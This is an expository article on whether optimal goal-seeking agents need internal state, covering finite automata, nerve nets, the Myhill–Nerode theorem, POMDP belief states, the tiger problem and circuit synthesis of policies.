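# Whether optimal goal-seeking agents need internal state: circuit and automaton representations of rational agents

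## Agents, circuits and registers: what internal state means (1943 to 1967)

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information from an environment and acts on that environment. Thermostats, chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are all agents. Many agents also keep something from one moment to the next, such as a count or a map. Anything an agent keeps that can affect its later actions is its internal state. Researchers in automata theory, the mathematical study of machines that move between states, have long asked whether an agent needs internal state to pursue its goal as well as possible, and researchers in artificial intelligence still study the question. The answer depends largely on what the agent can see, what its goal refers to, how large the agent may be and where the record of the past is stored.

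### The agent function and the agent program

At each step an agent receives a percept and produces an action. Its history is the sequence of percepts and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, from the information available to the agent.

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines a rational agent as one that picks, for every possible sequence of percepts, the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given those percepts and whatever knowledge the designer built in. Let U be the score of a complete run of the environment. A policy π is optimal if E[U | π] ≥ E[U | π′] for every alternative policy π′, and an agent with such a policy is called optimal, or perfectly rational. Rationality depends only on the expected score, so in the chapter's example, a pedestrian who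 crosses an empty street acts rationally even though a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills him.

The performance measure scores states of the environment rather than states of the agent, because an agent graded on its own opinion could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Two agents that respond to every sequence of percepts with the same actions therefore earn the same score, even if they work differently inside. An agent's outward behaviour determines whether it is optimal, whatever internal state its mechanism uses to produce that behaviour.

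*Intelligent Agents* keeps the two apart by distinguishing the agent function from the agent program. The function maps each whole sequence of percepts to an action. It has the entire past as its argument, so it needs memory no more than addition does. The program runs on a physical device and gets only the current percept, because the environment supplies nothing else. If the right action depends on earlier percepts, something inside the device must have kept them. (For a deterministic agent the percepts alone fix the history, since anyone who knows the policy can recompute the past actions.)

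The crudest program stores every percept and looks up the resulting sequence in a table. With |P| possible percepts and a lifetime of T steps, the table has |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ entries. For one hour of driving with a single camera, the table would need more than 10 to the power 250 billion entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Such a table exists in principle for any agent function with a bounded lifetime, so every such function has a program, but the table's size is almost no guide to how much memory a sensible program would use.

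A toy case from the same chapter shows that a change in scoring can make memory useful even when the environment and sensors stay the same. A vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, A and B, and perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It cleans a dirty square and otherwise moves to the other one. This policy is memoryless because it uses only the present percept. The policy is optimal if the agent earns one point per clean square per step for 1,000 steps and clean squares stay clean. If the agent also loses a point for every move, the policy does badly, because the agent keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. A better agent stops once it is certain that both squares are clean. The percept "A, clean" is not enough to establish this, because it is the same for an agent that has just come from B and one that has just been switched on. One bit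 of memory lets the agent distinguish these cases and score better.

### Circuits, registers and machines

A combinational circuit is a network of Boolean gates (and, or, not) with no storage, so its output depends only on its present input. Such a circuit can implement any deterministic memoryless policy over finitely many percepts, with the input wires carrying the percept as a string of bits and the output wires encoding the action.

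A register is an element that holds a value from one step to the next. Add registers to a combinational circuit, feed their contents back in as extra inputs, and the result is a sequential circuit. With b one-bit registers it has 2ᵇ possible states, which makes it a finite-state machine. The standard mathematical form carries the name of George Mealy, whose *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) gave formal procedures for designing such circuits where engineers had relied on intuition. A Mealy machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and two functions:

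- next state = δ(present state, percept)
- action = λ(present state, percept)

Both δ and λ are combinational, so all the memory is in the state. If the machine has just one state, λ depends only on the percept and the policy is memoryless. A policy with any fixed finite number of states is called a finite-state controller in later literature. In Edward Moore's variant, the action depends only on the state. Converting a Mealy machine to that form multiplies the number of states by at most the number of actions, so the choice between the two forms does not affect the argument here.

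A register machine also has finitely many registers, but unlike hardware registers, each can hold any whole number. A program acts on them with instructions such as "add one" and "subtract one, or jump if the register is zero". Marvin Minsky's textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) includes the result that, with a suitable coding of the input, a machine with two such registers can do whatever a Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape) can do. A finite number of registers therefore guarantees finite memory only if each register has finitely many values, as it does in hardware.

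### Nets with and without loops

The study of what such machines can retain began with McCulloch and Pitts (1943), whose paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* modelled a neuron as a unit that either fires or stays quiet. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. The wiring between neurons is fixed. They found that what a net of these neurons can compute depends on whether it contains a circle, their term for a chain of neurons that leads back to its own beginning.

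Nets without circles correspond to formulas of propositional logic with time delays. Their worked example is a sensory illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while longer contact produces only cold. Let W and C stand for the firing of the warmth and cold receptors. The two sensations then follow the rules

- heat at t, if W(t−1), or if C(t−3) and not C(t−2)
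- cold at t, if C(t−2) and C(t−1)

and a handful of neurons without any loop carries them out. A net like this is not memoryless. Every neuron takes one step to respond, so a chain of neurons works as a delay line, and the net's output can depend on inputs from several steps back. In circuit terms it has registers but no feedback.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene determined exactly what these nets can detect. He found the 1943 paper's section on circles obscure and one of its formulas open to an apparent counterexample, so he worked the matter out again in August 1951. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, calls an event "definite" if, for some fixed k, the last k inputs determine whether it has occurred. With n input neurons, there are 2ⁿᵏ possible windows of length k. His general construction uses one detector neuron for each window that counts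 as an occurrence, plus a final neuron that fires if any detector does, so the output comes two steps late. Conversely, a loop-free net can detect only definite events, because any path back through the net reaches an input within a bounded number of steps.

Delay chains are a poor form of memory because they retain only a fixed window of past inputs. Kleene illustrates this with Solomon Grundy, who burns his hand on a stove on Monday. If he had only delay chains, one set of neurons would have to keep him off the stove on Tuesday, a partly different set on Wednesday, and so on. For an event at age ten to influence his behaviour at sixty, the chains would need more than a trillion neurons. If he lived longer than the chains could cover, he would forget the earliest day he still remembered with each new day.

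A single loop lets a net remember an event indefinitely. If a neuron M receives signals from itself and from an input neuron N, and either signal is enough to fire it, then M fires at every step after N first fires. M therefore stores one bit, which records whether N has fired at any earlier step. No loop-free net can do this.

The loop works only if M starts out quiet, since otherwise its firing would mean nothing. Kleene illustrates the importance of starting conditions with a joke about a navy that orders robots designed to abandon ship when they have smelled no rat for three hours and then sight land. Three moments after the crew switches them on in harbour, all of them go overboard, because their neurons started out quiet, the same state that three hours without a rat would have produced. The initial contents of the registers are therefore a part of the agent's design that can be wrong.

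Kleene showed that nets with loops, and finite automata in general, can detect exactly the "regular" events. These are the events one can build from definite events by taking one event or another, placing one event directly after another, or repeating an event any number of times. A net of the 1943 kind can produce any behaviour that a finite digital machine can produce.

Some simple events lie outside the class. For example, no finite automaton can check that its input has so far fired at every perfect square (times 1, 4, 9 and so on) and at no other time. After a firing at time s², the input should stay silent until (s+1)², which is 2s+1 steps later. A machine with r states must begin repeating a cycle of states within r steps of silence. Once 2s exceeds r, the cycle begins before the next square arrives, and the machine's state no longer indicates how long the silence has lasted.

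Learning also involves internal state. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net in which use creates new working synapses has an equivalent with fixed wiring and additional loops. By the definition used here, a connection strength that changes while the agent operates is internal state, even if the engineer who built the agent would not call it "memory".

### One state for each class of pasts

Kleene observed that a finite automaton can retain only which of a fixed number of classes its past belongs to. John Myhill and Anil Nerode instead started from the behaviour and asked how many classes it requires. Nerode (1958) published one version of the result in *Linear automaton transformations*. Myhill's version was still unpublished when Rabin and Scott (1959) presented both in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, for machines that read a string of symbols and output yes or no.

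Call two strings x and y equivalent if, for every continuation z, the correct answer for x followed by z is the same as for y followed by z. The number of equivalence classes is the smallest number of states a machine can have and still give the correct answers. It needs at least that many because, if x and y leave it in the same state, its answers will be the same for both after any continuation, so strings from different classes need different states. That many are enough because the classes can themselves serve as states. Reading a symbol s moves the machine from the class of x to the class of xs, and the new class is the same whichever string in the old class was read, because equivalent strings stay equivalent when the same symbol is added to both. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine can give the correct answers. Rabin and Scott give the example of strings made up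 of n zeros, a one, and n more zeros. A machine that accepts exactly these strings would need a separate state for every n.

An agent acts at every step instead of answering once at the end. Vardhan (2026), in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, carries the idea over to that case. A deterministic behaviour, meaning a function from percept strings to action strings, has a finite-state implementation exactly when it meets three conditions:

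- It emits one action for each percept.
- It never revises past actions: the actions for a longer percept string begin with the actions for any shorter string that the longer one extends.
- Its pasts fall into finitely many classes, where two pasts share a class if every continuation draws the same further actions after both.

The second condition excludes, for instance, a rule whose first action depends on whether the whole string will have odd or even length. Any agent that acts in real time meets the first two conditions almost by construction, so the third is the main restriction. The proof closely follows Nerode's. The classes become the states, and the action on percept o after past u is the last symbol the behaviour assigns to the string uo. The theorem is a modest mathematical step from the work of the 1950s, but it states the condition in terms of agents and shows that "finite memory"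 as a property of behaviour is equivalent to "finite memory" as a property of machines.

An agent with finitely many states can still depend on inputs from arbitrarily long ago. Vardhan describes an agent that reads a binary number one digit at a time and, at each step, reports the remainder when the number read so far is divided by k. Every digit since the start affects the answer, but k states are enough, because when the agent reads digit b it replaces the old remainder r with the remainder of 2r + b.

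His counterexample is similar to Kleene's. The agent emits a 1 whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square, and a 0 otherwise. For any two pasts with m and n ones, where n is larger, the same run of further 1s can bring the smaller count to a square q² with 2q + 1 greater than n − m. The larger count then lies strictly between q² and (q+1)², so the two pasts require different actions. Each count therefore forms its own class, and because there are infinitely many classes, no finite-state machine can produce the behaviour. A register machine can, by keeping the count in one register. After N steps the count needs about log₂ N bits, whereas a full record of the binary input would need N. The behaviour is not finite-state because no fixed memory bound is enough forever, but an actual agent would need very little memory over its lifetime.

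These theorems give the smallest machine only for a fixed behaviour, whereas a goal usually leaves a choice of behaviours. Several may score equally well, and an optimal agent needs only as much memory as the one that requires the least.

### A cue, a corridor and a junction

In a small example, an agent sees a sign that reads L or R with equal probability. It then takes ten identical steps along a corridor to a junction, where it must turn the way the sign indicated. There are four possible percepts (L, R, corridor and junction), so two bits encode each one.

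A memoryless policy has to treat all arrivals at the junction alike. If it turns left there with probability p, it succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for every p, so randomising does not help.

An agent that keeps a full record reaches the end of the corridor with eleven stored percepts, one of the sign and ten of the corridor. This record takes 22 bits, and the agent always succeeds. A loop-free delay line that passes along only whether each percept was an L needs eleven one-bit registers, and it fails if the corridor is one step longer.

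The smallest machine that always succeeds has two states, hence one bit:

| State | Percept L | Percept R | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | go on; state left | go on; state right | go on; state left | turn left |
| right | go on; state left | go on; state right | go on; state right | turn right |

Either state can be the starting state, because the sign overwrites it. One state is too few because the pasts "L, then ten corridor steps" and "R, then ten corridor steps" require different actions on the same next percept, so they belong to different classes. Two are enough because nothing else about the past affects which action is right. The machine does not count its steps and works for a corridor of any length.

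The one-bit requirement is specific to this task and these sensors. If a second copy of the sign stood at the junction, the agent would need no memory. If the junction looked exactly like the corridor, the agent would have to count its steps as well as remember the cue. Each combination of a cue and a number of corridor steps from zero to ten would then be a separate class, making 22 classes, which require five bits. If the agent could walk along the left or right wall and feel which one it was touching, its position would store the bit and its registers could stay empty.

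### Four questions in one

"Does an optimal agent need internal state?" runs together several questions with different answers, and the corridor helps to separate them.

The first concerns an agent that receives its whole history as input at every step. At the junction, that history is twelve percepts, or 24 bits, and a combinational circuit can read the sign directly from the relevant wires. The circuit needs no state, but something outside it must store the history, and the input must widen as the history grows. Rabin and Scott showed that a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input recognises no more sets of strings than one that reads the input once from left to right. The one-pass machine can use finite memory in place of rereading, although it may need more states.

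How well an agent can act on its present percept alone depends on what that percept reveals. Decision theorists call a problem a Markov decision process (MDP) when the agent sees the full state of the environment, and that state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. If the agent sees only percepts that depend on the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The corridor is a POMDP because at the junction the percept no longer shows which turn is correct.

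When a task requires internal state, a finite number of states is not always enough. Two are enough for the corridor. But if an agent earns a point for every correct answer in the perfect-square task over an unlimited run, it cannot achieve an optimal score with any finite number, because every finite-state machine eventually makes mistakes.

The last question is whether the state has to represent what the agent believes. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state of the environment, given the history. In the corridor, the stored bit can be read as a belief that the correct turn is left or as a switch that sets the turn, and the machine is the same either way. If the sign is right only 80 per cent of the time, the correct belief gives the indicated turn a probability of 0.8. The best policy still follows the sign, and the same one-bit machine carries it out without storing that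 probability in any register.

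## Belief states: how much of the past an optimal agent must keep (1960 to 1998)

### When the agent sees the whole state

An agent that sees the full state of its environment can often act optimally without any memory. The standard case is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over an unlimited run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite. Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that every such process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the present state and works from any starting state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman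 and Cassandra, 1998) begins its account of harder problems with this result.

To see why the past drops out, suppose an agent knows its whole history and has one step left. In state s it can earn at most the largest R(s, a), however it got there. With two steps left, it has to weigh the immediate reward against the value of the state it will reach. The reward depends only on s and a, the odds of the next state depend only on s and a, and the value of that next state again has nothing to do with history. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Discounting makes very distant rewards negligible, so the conclusion also holds for an unlimited run, where the best achievable value V* satisfies the Bellman equation:

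V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ], summing over s′

The history does not appear in it. An agent that always picks an action attaining the maximum is optimal, and a combinational circuit can implement the resulting table of one action per state. Randomising cannot improve on this, because the value of a mixture of actions is the average of their values, which never exceeds the highest.

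The theorem requires an unlimited run. If the run ends after a known number of steps, the best action can depend on how many remain, so the agent needs a clock in its percept or in a register. The reward must also depend only on the present state and action. The theorem does not cover the vacuum cleaner that is penalized for each move, because its sensor shows only the square it is on. If it could see both squares, it could stop at the right moment without its one bit of memory.

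### Hiding the state

A POMDP adds to an MDP a finite set of percepts and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of percept o after action a has led to state s′. Howard had described an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, and Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, added fog over the pond to represent partial observability.

The agent can still work out how likely each state is. Let b(s) be its present probability for state s. After action a, and before any new percept, the probability of being in s′ is Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over s. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the probability of the percept in s′ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

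b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the total probability of the percept, which is the numerator summed over all s′. The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the new percept.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a row of four squares whose third square is the goal. The other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares with equal probability. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent observed the same thing both times, but it now has good reason to think that it started on square 4, where the wall has blocked its moves east, and that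 it should head west.

### Why the belief is enough

Suppose two histories lead to the same belief b, and a plan fixes what the agent will do after each possible string of further percepts. Given the present state, the past does not affect what happens next, so the plan has some expected future score V(s) from each state s, whichever history came before. An agent that does not know the state can expect Σ b(s)V(s), which is the same after both histories because b is the same. Rewards already earned may differ, but no plan can change them, so a plan that is best after one history is best after the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

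Several people reached this result in the 1960s, and later accounts divide the credit differently. *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Shiryaev with the reduction from hidden states to probability distributions. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, credit Eugene Dynkin with showing that the probabilities are sufficient. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström is also often cited for *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which treated finitely many states and actions over a limited number of steps. Monahan adds that Charlotte Striebel proved sufficiency for a wide class of control problems at about the same time.

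The result turns a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action a with belief b is Σ b(s)R(s, a), and the update rule gives the probability of each next belief. Under discounting, there is again an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which is now the current belief. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this reward looks strange, because the agent seems to be rewarded for believing that it is in a good state. But the agent cannot delude itself, because its belief comes from a correct model of the environment, so the reward for a belief equals the agent's true expected reward.

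The result depends heavily on that assumption of a correct model. In the POMDPs that Monahan surveys, the decision maker knows every transition probability and sensor error rate, and is uncertain only about the current state. The belief must also be the full probability distribution over states. An agent that stored only the most probable state could not tell when it was lost, so it would not know when to stop and look at a map.

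In a Mealy machine, the belief is the state, the Bayesian update is δ and the policy is λ. The history grows at each step, while a belief over n states is always a list of n numbers. But those numbers are real, and Lovejoy stresses in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that even two hidden states give uncountably many possible beliefs. A finite circuit therefore cannot represent every belief exactly.

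### Finitely many plans for infinitely many beliefs

With a limited number of steps left, the best value has a simple shape as a function of the belief. A plan for t steps is a tree with an action at the root, a branch for each percept, another action at the end of each branch, and so on. If α(s) is the plan's expected score from state s, its expected score from belief b is Σ b(s)α(s). This is linear in b, so the graph of each plan's score is a straight line when there are two hidden states and a flat surface when there are more.

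The number of plans is finite, and the agent picks the best one for its belief. The optimal value at each belief is therefore the highest of finitely many straight lines or flat surfaces, one for each plan. Such a function is piecewise linear and convex, as Smallwood and Sondik proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). A single plan is optimal across the whole range of beliefs where its line or surface is highest.

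Because the value function is convex, an observation that carries no penalty never lowers the agent's expected score. The agent's belief before observing is the average of the beliefs it may hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities, and convexity makes the average value of those later beliefs at least the value of the average belief. If observing does carry a penalty, the penalty may exceed the gain.

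With three actions and two percepts, the number of plans grows from 27 for two steps to more than 14 million for four. Most of these plans are not best for any belief. Sondik's doctoral thesis of 1971 gave the first exact method for finding the plans that are best for some belief. The 1973 version of the algorithm omitted some necessary checks. In an example of Lovejoy's, it would assign a value of 2.04 to a belief whose best value is at least 2.08. The error does not affect the theorem about the shape of the function.

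### The tiger problem

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is small enough to work by hand. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. Listening subtracts 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening either door resets the problem with the tiger placed at random, and the percept that follows carries no information.

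Let q be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, starting at 0.5. One sound from the left gives

q = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second sound from the left gives

q = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second sound comes from the right instead, q returns to 0.5.

With one step left, opening the right door is worth 10q − 100(1 − q), or 110q − 100, and listening is worth −1. Opening the right door is therefore better than listening when q exceeds 0.90. Its expected score is −6.5 at q = 0.85, after a single sound, and about +6.7 at q = 0.97. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110q, so the optimal value consists of three straight line segments that meet at q = 0.10 and q = 0.90.

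With two steps left, opening a door first is never better than listening first, whatever the agent believes. Opening the right door resets the tiger, after which the best last move is to listen, for a total of 110q − 101. The agent can get the same total by listening first and then opening the right door whatever it hears, and it does better if the sound could change its choice. Two plans that start with listening differ only in what they do after an unexpected sound. The boundary between them is at q = 0.98, because an agent more confident than that would still be above 0.90 after one contrary sound.

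Three steps are enough for the agent to gain by listening before it opens a door. Starting from q = 0.5, it listens twice. If the two sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745, it opens the door opposite the one they indicate. If they disagree, it listens once more, because opening a door would have an expected value of −45. Its expected total is 2.72 points. If it opened a door at once, it would expect to lose 45 points on that step and at least two more over the remaining two steps.

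Over an unlimited discounted run, the policy stops changing from step to step. Kaelbling and colleagues computed it backwards from the last step and found the same structure at every step from the 56th to the 105th, where their algorithm reached the limit of its precision. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door.

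The paper represents this rule as a "plan graph", a finite-state controller. Its state is the difference between the two counts, from −2 to 2, and opening a door resets the difference to zero. These five states fit in three bits. The designer used beliefs and Bayes' rule to find the graph, but the agent that runs it does not calculate probabilities.

A poorer sensor requires more memory. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent must hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door, so the difference can take eleven values. A lead of four would put its belief at 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.90 that applies when only one step remains. In the long run, listening again is still better because the agent can use what it hears before risking 100 points. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general bound on the size of the best plan graph in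 terms of the size of the problem.

### When a finite number of states is enough

Starting from a belief of 0.5, the tiger agent only ever holds five beliefs (roughly 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97), one for each state of its controller. Its registers are small because few beliefs can arise. But a small controller can also be optimal when infinitely many beliefs are possible.

Suppose an agent earns a point at each step for correctly naming the position of a hidden switch, up or down. The switch flips with probability 0.3 between steps, and a sensor reads it correctly with probability 0.85. The agent's answers don't affect the switch. Different strings of readings of the same length lead to different beliefs, so the number of possible beliefs doubles at every step. Yet before each new reading the probability of "up" is always between 0.3 and 0.7, because the switch may just have flipped.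 A reading of "up" raises this probability to at least about 0.71, and a reading of "down" lowers it to at most about 0.29, so the best answer is always the latest reading. Although the belief contains a good deal of information about the past, an optimal agent can discard all of it and use a circuit without registers.

In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), Sondik introduced "finitely transient" policies, for which infinitely many beliefs reduce to finitely many states. A policy divides the beliefs into regions, each with its own action. It is finitely transient if there is a fixed number of steps after which the belief can never land on a boundary between regions, whatever the starting belief and percepts.

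Sawaki and Ichikawa, who found parts of Sondik's paper unclear, restated the condition in a way that shows where the finite machine comes from. Their process starts with the boundaries of the policy. It adds every belief that one update could carry onto a boundary, then every belief that two updates could carry there, and so on. If it stops adding beliefs after finitely many rounds, the resulting lines divide the beliefs into finitely many cells. The policy takes the same action at every belief in a cell, and each percept sends all of those beliefs into the same next cell. The agent therefore needs to remember only which cell it is in, and the cells are the states of a finite-state controller. The policy's value is piecewise linear even over an unlimited run.

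In the switch problem the only boundary is at 0.5, and no update gives exactly that value, so the process ends at once. If the switch never flips, the process does not end. The best answer in that case is the position the sensor has reported more often. The size of that position's lead can matter however large it is, because a long enough run of contrary readings will cancel it. No finite controller can follow this rule forever, but a register machine can, by storing the lead in one register.

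Sondik's condition is sufficient for a piecewise linear value, but it is not necessary. Sawaki and Ichikawa stated that the two were equivalent, whereas John Goulionis and D. Stengos (2011) describe the condition as stronger than necessary. In a simple example that supports them, the agent with the fixed switch has two actions that have identical effects and always earn nothing, and it changes from one to the other at a belief of 0.5. Its policy is not finitely transient, because beliefs can keep returning to the boundary, but its value is zero everywhere and therefore piecewise linear. A one-state controller that always takes the first action has the same value.

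With discounting, an agent that fails the condition can still get arbitrarily close to the best score with finitely many states. After t steps, the remaining rewards can add at most γᵗM/(1 − γ) to the total, where M is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The designer can choose t large enough to make this amount negligible and give the agent the best plan for t steps. This plan is a finite tree, so a finite machine can follow it by storing its position in the tree, although the tree may be enormous. Without discounting, the argument fails, and whether any policy can reach a given score is undecidable in general.

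The sufficiency theorem thus sets an upper limit on what an optimal agent has to remember. Histories with the same belief never need separate states, so an agent that holds the exact belief can discard its history. The agent can also merge different beliefs whenever one plan is optimal for all of them, because it can then carry out that plan without knowing which belief it started from. Proving that agents must store particular information requires further assumptions about their tasks.

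## Turning a goal into a circuit (1985 to 1990)

### From a goal to a truth table

If an agent has finitely many percepts and actions and runs for exactly T steps, a designer can mechanically turn any goal into a Boolean circuit. The designer needs to know the probability Pr(o | h, a) of each next percept o after history h and action a, and the expected score u(h, a) of a complete run that ends with action a after history h. The score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards, nor the environment an MDP.

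The procedure is backward induction. At the last step, the value Q(h, a) of an action is simply u(h, a). Earlier values follow from later ones:

- V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a)
- Q(h, a) = Σ Pr(o | h, a) V(hao), summed over o

Here hao is the history h followed by action a and percept o. After each history, the policy takes an action with the highest Q. No other policy can beat it at the last step. If none can beat it from step t + 1 onwards, an agent that takes action a at step t can expect at most Q(h, a), so an action with the highest Q is also best at step t. These equations resemble the Bellman equation, except that V depends on the whole history instead of the current state.

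The designer then writes the policy in bits, giving each percept and each action a binary code, with a spare percept code for steps that have not happened yet. Past actions need no input wires, since the percepts determine them. The truth table has one row for every possible setting of the input wires, and each row gives the code of the chosen action. For each output bit, the designer adds an AND gate for every row in which that bit is 1, with NOT gates on the inputs that are 0 in that row. Each AND gate switches on only for its own row, and an OR gate combines their outputs. The finished circuit is combinational and acts optimally, provided that something else supplies the whole history at every step. The number of rows doubles with each extra input wire, and researchers soon disputed whether such circuits could ever be practical.

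The cue-and-corridor task shows how far a table can shrink. Let two bits x and y encode each percept: 00 for L, 01 for R, 10 for the corridor and 11 for the junction. The action also has two bits: "turn", and "right", which sets the direction and has no effect while "turn" is 0. A history of twelve percepts takes 24 wires, so the table has 16,777,216 rows. Only 24 of them can ever occur, one for each sign at each of the twelve steps, and the designer can fill in the others in whatever way is convenient. If the wires for future steps carry zeros, two formulas are correct on all 24 rows:

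- turn = x₁₂ and y₁₂
- right = y₁

The whole agent is one AND gate and a wire from the first percept.

### Registers in place of input wires

A robot in the corridor receives one percept at a time, so it has to store the earlier ones itself. The simplest way is to leave the gates unchanged and add a shift register, a row of registers in which every stored percept moves along one place at each step. A run of T steps needs T − 1 places, which in the corridor means 22 one-bit registers. When the robot is at the junction, the stored sign has just reached the last place.

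The designer can now remove registers by merging histories. Two histories can share a state if a single plan for the rest of the run is optimal after both. Continuations that can never occur do not matter, so nobody has to decide what the corridor agent should do if it meets a second sign. Merging everything that can be merged leaves the two-state machine, with one register s that holds 0 for left and 1 for right:

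- next s = (y and not x) or (s and x)
- turn = x and y
- right = s

When x is 0, the percept is a sign and the register takes its value from y. When x is 1, the register keeps its value. This version has one register and five gates, while the shift-register version has 22 registers and one gate.

Ties between optimal actions complicate the merging. For example, an agent might see one of three signs and then, one step later, a panel with buttons a, b and c. Either a or b earns the point after the first sign, either b or c after the second, and either a or c after the third. Backward induction can select any of these actions. If the designer chooses a, b and c respectively, the agent needs three states and therefore two one-bit registers. If the designer chooses b after the first two signs and a after the third, the agent needs only two states and one register.

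One state would be too few because no single button works after all three signs, but any two of the three histories could share a state. Histories therefore don't fall into fixed classes here, unlike in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which starts from a single fixed behaviour. To find the smallest optimal agent, the designer has to compare different ways of breaking the ties. A policy computed without considering memory may use more of it than the goal requires.

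### A register machine for an unlimited run

Without a last step, the truth table would be infinite. A register machine can still carry out the policy if the policy is computable, meaning that some program computes the right action from any finite history. The machine stores the history as a single whole number, H, which starts at 0. The percepts are numbered from 1 to k, and when percept d arrives, the machine replaces H with kH + d. Because no percept is numbered 0, different histories always give different values of H.

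The machine can do this with the simplest instructions. It subtracts one from the register holding H and adds k to an empty register, repeating this until the first register reaches zero. The second register then holds kH, and the machine adds d. It copies the result and runs the policy's program on the copy, so the original is still there for the next step. The program and the number of registers never change, but the numbers in the registers grow without limit.

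In the corridor example, L, R, corridor and junction are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4. At the junction, H is 8,388,608 if the sign read L and 12,582,912 if it read R, and the machine uses this number to choose which way to turn. Either number takes 24 bits, the same as the full history. The method is far too slow to be practical, since the last update alone takes more than ten million additions and subtractions, but it shows that a fixed program with finitely many registers can use a history of any length.

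The assumption that the policy is computable is substantial. With discounting and a computable environment, a program can calculate each action's expected score to any desired precision. But if two actions are exactly tied, a program that keeps calculating until it finds a difference will never stop. It can avoid this by choosing any action within a small margin of the best, but then it is only approximately optimal.

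### What a register knows

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at SRI International in California, set out to build robot controllers as sequential circuits. Most robots of the time chose their actions by planning, searching through sequences of actions while the world kept changing. A circuit of fixed depth always produces its output within the same short time. But designers wanted to describe a robot by what it knew and what it was trying to do, and it was not obvious what a circuit could be said to know.

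Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the usual view, on which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, instead defined knowledge by correlation. Any part x of a machine, such as a register, knows a proposition p in a given world state if p is true in every possible world state where x has the same value. Researchers called this approach situated automata because what the machine knows depends on the environment in which it is situated.

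The definition satisfies the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge. Sort the possible world states into groups, one for each value of x. Then x knows p exactly when p is true throughout the group that contains the actual state. The axioms follow directly:

- Whatever x knows is true, because the actual state belongs to its own group.
- If x knows p and knows that p implies q, then x knows q, because q must also hold throughout the group.
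- If x knows p, then x knows that it knows p. If x does not know p, it knows that it does not. Whether p holds throughout the group is the same question for every state in the group.

Knowledge in this sense doesn't require a stored sentence. A single bit can know infinitely many propositions, since it knows every consequence of anything it knows. This would be absurd as a psychological theory, but Fagin, Halpern and Vardi stress in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986) that this notion of knowledge is external. Designers use it to reason about a machine, which may itself be unable to answer any question about what it knows.

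Under this definition, a 0 in the corridor agent's register does not by itself carry the information that the sign read L, because the register may also hold 0 at the very first step, before the agent has processed a sign that reads R. Combined with the percept "corridor", it does carry that information, because the percept rules out the first step. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, use the term "spatial monotonicity" for the general rule that two locations together carry at least the information that each carries alone. This lets a designer build parts separately and combine them without losing information.

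The information a location carries also depends on how the rest of the agent behaves. If the agent walks along the left wall after reading L and the right wall after reading R, contact with the left wall indicates that the sign read L. If it chose a wall at random, that contact would indicate nothing about the sign.

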